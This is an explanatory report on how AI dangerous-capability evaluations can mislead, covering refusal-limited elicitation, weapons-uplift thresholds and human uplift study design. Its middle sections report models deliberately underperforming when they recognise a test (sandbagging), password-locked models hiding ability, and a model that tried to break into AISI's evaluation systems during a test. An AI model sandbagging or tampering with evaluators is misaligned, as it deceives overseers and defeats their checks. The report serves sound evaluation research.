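They showed why with four models from 2024 and a set of chemistry questions related to weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45% correctly. But when the questions took the form of open requests that a safety filter classed as unsafe, GPT-4o complied with half of them, and o1 and Gemini with only 10–15%. An evaluator who used those requests and marked every refusal as wrong could not have scored o1 above about 15%, and would have struggled to tell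 it from a model that knew much less.

The score after refusal training is useful for measuring how much help an ordinary user can get through the developer's own service. It does not cover users who get around the refusals with carefully worded prompts, customers who can fine-tune the model, or thieves who steal the weights. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that Google had published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, even though customers could fine-tune it. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it still refused. Meta had described some hacking tests as run "without guardrails", but the model kept refusing. OpenAI's report on o1 compared versions with and without safeguards. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the released versions.

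The gap is even larger for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals with little loss of ability. When Bowen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 3 models, the models refused far less and kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions. The user can then fine-tune the model for the harmful task, add tools and run it as often as the hardware allows, without the developer monitoring any of it. If someone finds a better method a year later, the developer can't recall the weights. The relevant result for an open-weight release is therefore the score after refusals have been removed and the model has been fine-tuned, and a low score from the version that still refuses provides very little reassurance.

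### Testing elicitation on abilities that researchers hid

Researchers don't know the full ability of an ordinary model, so they can't directly measure how much an evaluation missed. They get round this by hiding an ability they know the model has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with the password.

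Fine-tuning worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, though multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many the researchers used. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, rewarding the model for good answers still often worked. Fine-tuning is least reliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could write the demonstrations.

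*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial exercise in detecting sandbagging, which means concealing ability during a test. One team from AISI and two other organisations prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify those two. Using transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

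Training on one correct demonstration of the task under test restored the full performance of every underperforming model, while training on other tasks did not reliably remove the underperformance. It was still hard to tell which models had been underperforming deliberately, because training on the demonstration sometimes improved honest models too. But a developer deciding on safeguards mainly needs to know how capable the model is, and can find that out without establishing why it scored low at first.

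Later work supports this. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered nearly all the hidden ability of eleven locked models by changing their internal activity. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a lock installed by researchers may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model develops by itself. Some groups now build tougher locks, such as the one described in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which alters a model's internal representations as well as its answers. These experiments show that fine-tuning is a much stronger check than prompting, but they don't measure the gap in any real evaluation.

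AISI's protocol covers the ordinary case, in which nobody hid anything but the evaluators may have done a poor job. It calls for evaluators to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test questions out of the material they use for tuning, fix glaring failures, and record which techniques helped and which did not. It also relates the elicitation effort to the attacker, because a lone novice and a well-funded group differ in skill, expertise and computing power. A weak set-up can be a fair model of the novice, as long as the developer doesn't use it to draw conclusions about the group.

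### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Two kinds of test provide evidence of this, and they support different conclusions.

Behaviour tests examine what a model chooses to do, for example whether it deceives a user. If the model behaves better because it has recognised the test, the result is too optimistic. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns of this effect and adds that different benchmarks of test awareness measure only partly related things. The effect is a serious problem for claims about a model's character, but it is not evidence that the model got a biology question wrong on purpose.

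A capability test can understate a model's abilities if the model deliberately underperforms. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports an experiment in which the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 answered ordinary questions, some with a note saying that they stood in for dangerous abilities and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it. After further training convinced it that the test was real and that high scores would bring a penalty, the figure rose to 96%. Evaluators seldom tell a model the purpose of a test so plainly, so 43% is not an estimate of how often models underperform in practice. The experiment does show that a current model can deliberately lower its score without being trained to do so.

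Whether a model underperforms also depends on the kind of task. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), prompts designed to make models more aware of the test increased underperformance, but on coding tasks, models said they intended to do badly and then wrote correct programs.

Models can also cheat, which raises their scores. AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. If such an attempt succeeded, evaluators who didn't read the transcript could credit the model with a skill it does not have.

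### Old models in academic papers

Developers and critics also cite academic studies as evidence of what AI cannot do, but many of those studies tested models that were already out of date. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of general capability. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind, a distance about 30% larger than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This lag was growing by about four points a year.

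That figure depends on an assumption about when tests were run. Most papers did not give a date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any experiments, so they cannot say how many conclusions a newer model would overturn. Papers with negative findings did not use significantly older models than papers with positive ones.

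Missing details are a more general problem than old models. Among papers with available full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 21% stated whether that feature was on. Yet about half of all abstracts in the audit drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit is relevant to arguments like Cohere's, which rely on published research into older models, but it did not cover developers' own safety tests, which normally use the newest model.

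### How far to trust a low score

Most of these faults make a model look weaker than it is. They cast doubt on reassuring results but not on alarming ones, because poor prompting cannot explain why a model succeeded. The exceptions, which can inflate a score, are cheating, memorised answers, and more feedback or attempts than any attacker would have. A reader can check for each of these.

On InterCode, the basic agent solved about a third as many tasks as the improved agent with the same model. If a test would detect an ability only a third of the time, and the model fails it, a 50% initial probability that the model has the ability falls only to about 40%. A developer with such a result has learned very little about whether the model is safe, and the remedy is to elicit the model's abilities more fully before relying on the result.

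Evaluators should share enough for others to understand and trust their results, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), advice from the Canadian government department ISED for an international network of evaluators. Before trusting a low score, a reader should be able to find:

- the exact model version, the date of the test and whether extended reasoning was on;
- whether the evaluators removed the model's refusals, and how often the version they tested still refused;
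- the tools, scaffold and prompting methods, and whether anyone read the failed runs to find faults in the set-up;
- the number of attempts, what counted as a success and what feedback the model received;
- the token budget, with scores at several budgets, so that the reader can see whether performance was still rising;
- whether the evaluators fine-tuned the model on correct demonstrations of the task, which matters most if the developer will release the weights or let customers fine-tune;
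- any checks for deliberate underperformance;
- the distance between the score and the level that would cause concern, compared with how much elicitation had already raised the score.

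## Checking where the danger threshold came from

Even if a developer tests a model's full capabilities, someone still has to decide what score is high enough to require safeguards. Critics say that developers choose these danger thresholds arbitrarily. A reader can check whether a threshold is arbitrary by tracing how the developer got from a level of harm to a test score.

### From tolerable harm to a test score

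Ideally, a developer would start with the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using a model of how attacks unfold to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that amount. Like the Frontier Model Forum, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks by their probability of success, but it then also multiplies by the harm a successful one causes. If a model changes only the probability of success, the formula can be turned round:

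tolerable increase in success probability = tolerable extra deaths per year ÷ (attempts per year × deaths per successful attack)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would accept one extra expected death a year, that attackers make two attempts a year, and that a successful attack kills 5,000 people. The tolerable increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds is then 1 ÷ (2 × 5,000), or 0.01 percentage points.

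The next step is to break the attack into stages and multiply the chances of completing each one. With five stages and a 20% chance at each, an attempt succeeds 0.032% of the time. A model that helped only with planning would have to raise the chance at that stage from 20% to about 26% to increase the total by 0.01 percentage points. The capability threshold would be the test score that corresponds to a chance of about 26% of planning successfully.

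The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. If there were twenty attempts a year instead of two, the limit for the planning stage would fall from 26% to 20.6%, barely above the starting point. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that simply multiplying the stages' probabilities can also understate the risk, because attackers may have several ways to complete a stage. Someone with two independent ways of getting materials, each with a 20% chance of working, has a 36% chance that at least one works.

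Developers have published few of the numbers this method needs. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers in December 2025, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A developer's safeguards imply a tolerance even if it states none, but outsiders can't examine an unstated tolerance. Immature methods may explain part of the problem. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk.

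The link between a test score and a real attack has also not been established. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it was unsure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

Developers therefore use capability as a stand-in for risk, and the resulting threshold can be too strict or too lax. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences. A threshold can also be too lax if more people attempt attacks than the developer assumed.

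### Anthropic's weapons-planning trial

Anthropic's trial for the two Claude 4 models, reported in May 2025, is unusual because the company published both the result and the cutoff it compared the result with. Anthropic's policy set the danger threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed this threshold needed the safeguards of ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's safety levels.

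Anthropic hired participants through two contractors and divided them into groups of 8 to 10. Each participant had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

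| Group | Average score | Ratio to control, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant also made at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to stop the plan from working.

Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that total uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, while five times or more would create significant additional risk. These figures were for real-world uplift. Anthropic considered a written plan a much weaker proxy, because a plan leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, but used a similar threshold for the trial to be conservative. The card gives the two figures without the inputs behind them, so readers can't repeat the derivation.

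The ratio of the rounded scores is 63 ÷ 25, or 2.52, which matches the published ratio apart from rounding. That ratio is very uncertain. If the control group's true average were 13 points higher and the Opus group's 13 points lower, the ratio would be 50 ÷ 38, or 1.3. If the errors went the other way, it would be 76 ÷ 12, or 6.3. These ratios range from almost no effect to well above the level that Anthropic called a significant additional risk.

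Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once. The card doesn't define the "±". If it means the standard error of each average, combining the errors in the usual way gives a ratio of roughly 2.5 ± 1.4. If it means the standard deviation between participants, each average is more precise, and the ratio is roughly 2.5 ± 0.5. The 2.8 line falls inside all of these ranges, so the trial could not establish which side of the line Claude Opus 4 was on.

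The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a control score of 25% limits the ratio to four, and even perfect plans could not have reached the five-times threshold. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold of 0.8 for "raw uplift". If that means the difference between the groups' scores, it could not have been reached either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The test could therefore cast doubt on a model's safety, but it could not have produced the result that Anthropic associated with significant danger.

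### Why Anthropic acted without proof

Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, so it was in the acceptable range. A developer that applied its own threshold literally could have cited the trial as evidence that the model needed no further safeguards. Anthropic instead judged the result close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, which applied at the time, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. Other evidence also made this hard to show for Claude Opus 4. Deloitte's red-teamers reported substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition process. The model also scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, for which a score below 50% ruled the capability out and a score above 80% ruled it in.

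Anthropic also had a practical reason, which it explained in *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Adopting the safeguards early let it develop and refine them before it was sure they were necessary, and it could remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. A false alarm would therefore have meant only some extra computing, security work and a few wrongly blocked requests. When a precaution is a small burden and the possible harm is large, a developer can make a reasonable decision without a precise threshold.

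Anthropic's treatment of Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to assess. The model's virology scores were 55% and 64%, both in the middle zone where Anthropic's own scheme called for additional evaluation. Anthropic described the model as below the rule-in line and released it without ASL-3. It had other grounds, including expert probing that found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor, and the lower uplift ratio. But the strength of its reassurance depends partly on what the "±" in that ratio means, which Anthropic did not define. The 95% range would extend well beyond 2.8 if the "±" is a standard error, but stop short of 2.8 if it is a standard deviation.

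The trial also tested only part of what the threshold covered. Because Anthropic gave priority to biology, it ran no chemical evaluations of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government institutes. It left nuclear and radiological testing to a US government agency and did not publish the results.

### Thresholds made of words

Most developers state their thresholds in words and give no number. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares the wording that its members used in May 2025:

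| Developer | Help that crosses the line | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift" for a non-expert | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | "significantly assist" people with a basic technical background | Online resources from 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | "significantly assist" an attacker with few resources | Not stated |
| Microsoft ("High" level) | "meaningful uplift" for an expert or someone with moderate skill | Not stated |
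| OpenAI ("High" level) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for a novice | Tools available in 2021 |

The Forum acknowledges that this wording makes it hard to compare companies. Two companies could look at the same trial, apply nearly identical policies and reach opposite decisions.

The baseline in a threshold matters as much as the adjective. If a company compares each model with whatever is currently available, the baseline rises as AI improves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk can then rise undetected. For example, if four successive models each help attackers 1.5 times as much as the one before, and the company dismisses each step as immaterial, the last model helps about five times as much as the original baseline. Comparing every model with what was available in a fixed year avoids this, though the Forum thinks a fixed baseline may become too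 inflexible as the surrounding risk changes.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) propose a measurable definition of "material uplift", a phrase used in the policy of Amazon, where most of them worked. They count uplift as material if access to the model improves at least one measure of an attack plan's quality by 10% or more of that measure's range, and the improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level. The effect must appear both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise a plan they wrote without it.

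They applied these criteria to an unreleased model in a trial with 527 participants. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon trained the model against the problem and updated its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the criteria when retested.

These criteria are much better than an adjective because Gupta and colleagues fixed them before collecting data and other researchers can apply them. But the numbers still come largely from convention. The researchers chose some supporting cut-offs in discussion with experts, such as the rule that at least 10% of sampled conversations must contain expert-level instruction. The model exceeded 10% in every domain, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Their cut-off for the likelihood of a successful attack has a firmer basis, because they calculated it from the record of real attempts. But nobody has agreed that attackers'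 historical success rate is a tolerable level of harm.

The 10% rule also works poorly for rare outcomes. Even with the model, the experts' average estimate of the chance that a biological plan would cause mass casualties was as low as 2.6%. If a model raised that chance from 1% to 3%, the danger would triple, but the increase would be only two points, far short of ten. The effect might show up on another measure, such as the plan's accuracy, but the rule and the requirement that both comparisons agree still bias the result towards finding uplift immaterial.

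The ten-point rule would have given a different impression of Anthropic's trial. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by 38 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 17, so both effects were large enough to count as material. Both models fell below 2.8 on Anthropic's ratio. The scales differ, and Gupta and colleagues require more than a large effect, but the choice between a ratio and a difference can decide whether a result looks alarming.

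### Cut-offs on public benchmarks

xAI chose numbers where other developers chose adjectives, and tied its decisions to cut-offs on public benchmarks. This has a real benefit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. Outsiders can run a public benchmark themselves and compare the score with the company's cut-off.

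A precise cut-off can still be arbitrary. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains that different risk scenarios involve different model behaviours. For instance, a terrorist group making chemical weapons would need a model with advanced scientific knowledge. This helps a developer choose what to test, but it doesn't establish the score at which scientific knowledge becomes dangerous. To justify a cut-off, a developer has to show how the score relates to an attacker's chance of success.

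Making a benchmark public can also bias its results, in a direction that depends on what it measures. If the questions leak into training data, a knowledge test will make the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. On a test of honesty or refusal, a model that has learned the expected answers will look safer than it is.

### Reports that leave out the reasoning

Publishing a score and a threshold is not enough if the developer never explains how they are connected. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies seldom explained why their results indicated safety, especially for biology and hacking.

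OpenAI, for example, described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its model o3 was close to saturating one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not say what further result would have meant that the model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area because the model did not consistently help with the key bottlenecks. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human comparison, and it did not say which score would have changed its conclusion.

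Stein-Perlman also criticized Anthropic for listing thresholds for many tests without explaining most of them or saying which tests decided the outcome. He called two of the thresholds "absurd", including the one for the planning trial. The cap on the ratio supports that criticism of the five-times line, but not of the 2.8 line, which a model could have crossed and which Anthropic treated cautiously.

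No identifiable company representative replied in the discussion below the post. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman mentioned an unnamed person at Anthropic who disagreed with him, but their dispute was about how many attempts to allow on a software test. Anthropic did partly defend leaving out information in its system card. It considered some weapons-related thresholds and results too sensitive to publish, and it shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners. Sensitivity is a good reason to withhold the contents of a test, but a weaker reason to withhold the general argument that connects a score with a conclusion.

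The companies' position changed within months. Stein-Perlman reported that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Once a developer admits this, its case for releasing the model depends on whether its safeguards work, and exactly where the old threshold was set matters less.

### How much an arbitrary line matters

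Many legal limits are partly conventional. Most American states set the drink-driving limit at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, while Utah sets it at 0.05%. Drivers don't suddenly become impaired at either figure, but a fixed limit lets the police act consistently, and the disagreement doesn't justify abolishing breath tests. Similarly, a developer can't justify skipping an evaluation merely by pointing out that the threshold of 2.8 could have been 2.5 or 3.2. The scores of 25% and 63% would be informative even without a threshold.

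The comparison is limited, however, because researchers have measured how crash risk rises with alcohol, which lets lawmakers choose a point on a known curve. Nobody has measured how the risk of a biological attack rises with a model's test score. This is less of a problem for hacking, where SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* considers the dangerous level better defined than it would be in biology. When the relationship between score and risk is unknown, a developer should state its assumptions and set the threshold low enough to allow for errors in them. Anthropic in effect lowered the threshold for Claude Opus 4 when it treated a score just below it as a failure to rule out danger.

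An arbitrary threshold does much more harm when the developer moves it after seeing the result. If a company would raise its threshold whenever a model crossed it, every model would be reported as below the threshold, and readers would learn nothing about the model from that result. They could still use the scores, but only if they ignored the company's verdict.

Actual cases are less clear-cut. Stein-Perlman notes that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called a set of laboratory-biology questions saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic again compared models with that test's threshold and didn't mention its earlier statement, though Claude Opus 4 received the stronger safeguards anyway. On a test of creative biology, specialists expected human experts to score about 10%, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already scored 41%. Anthropic then counted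 a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as only weak evidence of safety, and acknowledged that such comparisons can hide gradual change.

A company can also change the safeguards instead of the threshold. On 14 May 2025, days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision and recorded it in a public changelog. The protections that followed the capability decision were therefore narrower than those in the policy two weeks earlier, though the timing doesn't establish a motive.

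Some thresholds are biased even if nobody moves them. In June 2026, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argued that defining a threshold by a finished weapon makes it easier to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it. Showing that it has would require evidence from nearly the whole process of making the weapon, which no one can ethically collect, but one missing or uncertain step is enough to deny it. The post proposes warning levels based on things a company can measure, such as how long participants take or how often an expert has to correct them. Companies would commit to these levels before testing, so they would have less room to reinterpret an unwelcome result.

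This bias matters for Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers novel chemical or biological weapons. The company now treats several Claude models as past the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, from September 2026, agreed that this model was unlikely to have crossed the higher threshold. But it noted that the finding depended heavily on the judgement of a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no outside check of that judgement.

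## Checking the design of a human uplift study

Most biological danger thresholds depend on uplift, and an uplift study is the most direct way to measure it. Anthropic's planning trial was small, but four larger studies have shaped the public argument about biological risk. Three found no statistically significant benefit from access to a model and the fourth found a large benefit, so a developer can cite whichever suits its decision. Whether the citation is fair depends on the study's design.

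### Four studies and their results

Two human uplift studies date from January 2024 and tested models that are long out of date. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three play attackers and write a plan. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two unnamed language models. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test in which 100 people, half of them using GPT-4, researched five stages of a biological attack.

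The other two appeared in February 2026 and tested models from 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran with 153 participants. Luca Righetti, who had called for a trial of this kind in 2024, was one of the paper's senior authors. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, in which novices worked on biology problems entirely at a computer.

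| Study | Participants | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three, plus three extra teams | Plans scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale | p = 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students | Not significant after a correction |
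| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% | Ratio of 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at a computer | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | Odds ratio of 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 4.16 times as high for novices with models. The paper describes these novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but their accuracy was only about three and a half times as high.

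### Who takes part

Participants should resemble the people the developer's threshold describes. Mouton and colleagues suggested that each of RAND's twelve main teams include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to language models, so these teams were not novices. Three extra teams also had a model. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest scores of all fifteen teams. The third, made up of people skilled at getting round a model's refusals, scored highest at 5.24, though it started late and fewer experts graded its plan.

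Mouton and colleagues credit most of that score to careful reading of academic papers and conclude that a team's make-up mattered more than its access to a model. With only twelve main teams, such large differences between people could easily hide a modest effect of the model. The study also could not show whether a model helps novices, because no novice team worked without one.

OpenAI found a larger gain among biologists than among students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. But OpenAI gave the biologists a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of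 refusals.

Half the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who answered most of the written questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds for the programming tasks. Some had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have got more out of the models than a typical novice would.

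For the biology part of Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the life sciences. A threshold based on "basic technical backgrounds" might well cover graduate students, but a null result from this group is little evidence of whether a model would help them.

### What the control group may use

The control group can usually use the internet, and it is now difficult to keep them from using AI as well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, points out that search engines increasingly include AI answers and that participants may use a commercial chatbot after hours. Participants in the AI group may also tell people they know in the control group what a model told them. Any AI help that reaches the control group this way raises its scores, so the study understates uplift.

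Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the study's own devices and network, put the groups in separate rooms and forbade homework. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to avoid AI search features, but could monitor model use only on their own platform.

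A study can also restrict its control group too much. Hong and colleagues let participants read online forums but not post on them, and blocked email and messaging. These rules applied to both groups, but they limited the control group more, because participants with a language model could ask it questions instead. A real attacker without a model might get help from a stranger, so the rules could make the model seem more useful than it would be to a real attacker.

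### The task, the time and the training

A result applies directly only to the part of an attack that the task represents. The RAND and OpenAI studies tested planning and finding information. Participants in the laboratory trial did the work by hand, but they worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and completed the steps as separate exercises. Hong and colleagues therefore don't claim that anyone who passed could have set up a laboratory or carried out a whole project.

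The task must also leave room for the model to help. If nearly everyone fails, as happened in the laboratory trial, the groups will look alike whatever the model contributes. Giving both groups the crucial resource has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues found a benefit on all but one of their eight task sets. For that one, they had given every participant the key scientific paper, and finding it may have been where a model would have helped most. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence either way.

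The studies gave participants very different amounts of time. OpenAI's participants had one five-hour session, Zhang's had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, RAND's had up to 80 hours each over seven weeks, and Active Site's had 39 four-hour sessions. A short study can exaggerate uplift if the model merely speeds people up and those without it would have caught up later. On one laboratory task, the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. But in the computer-based study, scores with a model improved over time on most tasks while scores without one barely changed, so stopping early would have hidden some of the effect. Readers can tell which of these happened if a study reports scores at several points in time.

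Participants may not get a model's full ability if it refuses their requests or if they lack the skill to use it well. Mouton and colleagues used models that often refused, and one team gave up and "defaulted to using Google instead". In the OpenAI study, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error. Active Site switched off the filters that block dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues did not, but about 90% of their participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

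Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups, so the training could not create a difference between the groups. Four hours may still have been too little. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, although much laboratory work is visual. However, people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. In the computer-based study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, scoring 49% on one set of questions while novices with models scored 25%. An attacker who learned to use the model well, or to trust it more, could get more from it than these participants did.

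### Grading and the main outcome

Graders may score participants differently if they know who had the model, so good studies hide this from them, which is called blinding. Active Site had two coordinators collect and mix the samples before anyone else examined them, and instruments made most of the measurements. Written answers are harder to grade fairly. OpenAI blinded its graders but noticed that answers produced with GPT-4 tended to be longer and include more relevant details. Higher completeness scores might therefore reflect how much participants wrote down rather than how much they found out.

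Strict marking can have the opposite effect and understate how much a model helps. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Matthew Walsh (2024) criticised OpenAI's rule that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

Participants know whether they have the model, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Pay may also affect effort. Most of the people who answered the written questions in Zhang and colleagues' study were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave participants little reason to cheat. It also gave the control group little reason to persist with a hard question that a model could have answered in seconds, which may have inflated the measured uplift.

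Finally, researchers should choose their main outcome before they see any data. Otherwise they can pick whichever result looks best or, in a safety test, most reassuring. Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main outcome, completing all three core tasks, before participants started work. They later lowered the pass mark for one task and changed their statistical test, but they did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have known which group the changes would favor.

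### The dispute over OpenAI's significance test

OpenAI's study had no single main outcome. It measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and difficulty on five tasks, for two kinds of participant. With so many comparisons, some may look significant by luck. If a researcher makes ten independent comparisons and the model has no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons each would need a p-value below 0.005.

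After this correction, none of the differences was significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and so made no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called OpenAI's use of the statistical correction a misanalysis. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible effects without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI was obviously asking from the start whether people with the model were more accurate. He also objected that 25 people per group was very few, and that failing to find an effect can't prove that none exists.

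Marcus is right about the central question. A correction for multiple comparisons makes sense for deciding which tasks the model helped with, but one overall test doesn't need it, and it makes a real effect easier to miss. OpenAI wrote that for safety tests, false negatives may be much worse than false positives. "At most" was also the wrong phrase, because a non-significant average doesn't establish an upper limit.

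Some of his other arguments are weaker. On one task, 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and he described this as a fourfold increase. If GPT-4 had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable to it about 17% of the time, and he chose this task from several. He also compared the biologists' higher scores on all five tasks to five coins landing the same way. But the same people did all five tasks, so one unusually able group could have produced the whole pattern. There would have been much less to argue about if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome in advance.

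### How many people a study needs

To choose a sample size, researchers have to estimate how many people would succeed without the model and decide what increase they want to be able to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, a standard approximation is:

people per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from a statistical power of 80%. If 5% of people succeed with the internet alone and the model doubles that to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. Detecting a rise to 15% would take about 140 per group, and a rise to 20% about 70.

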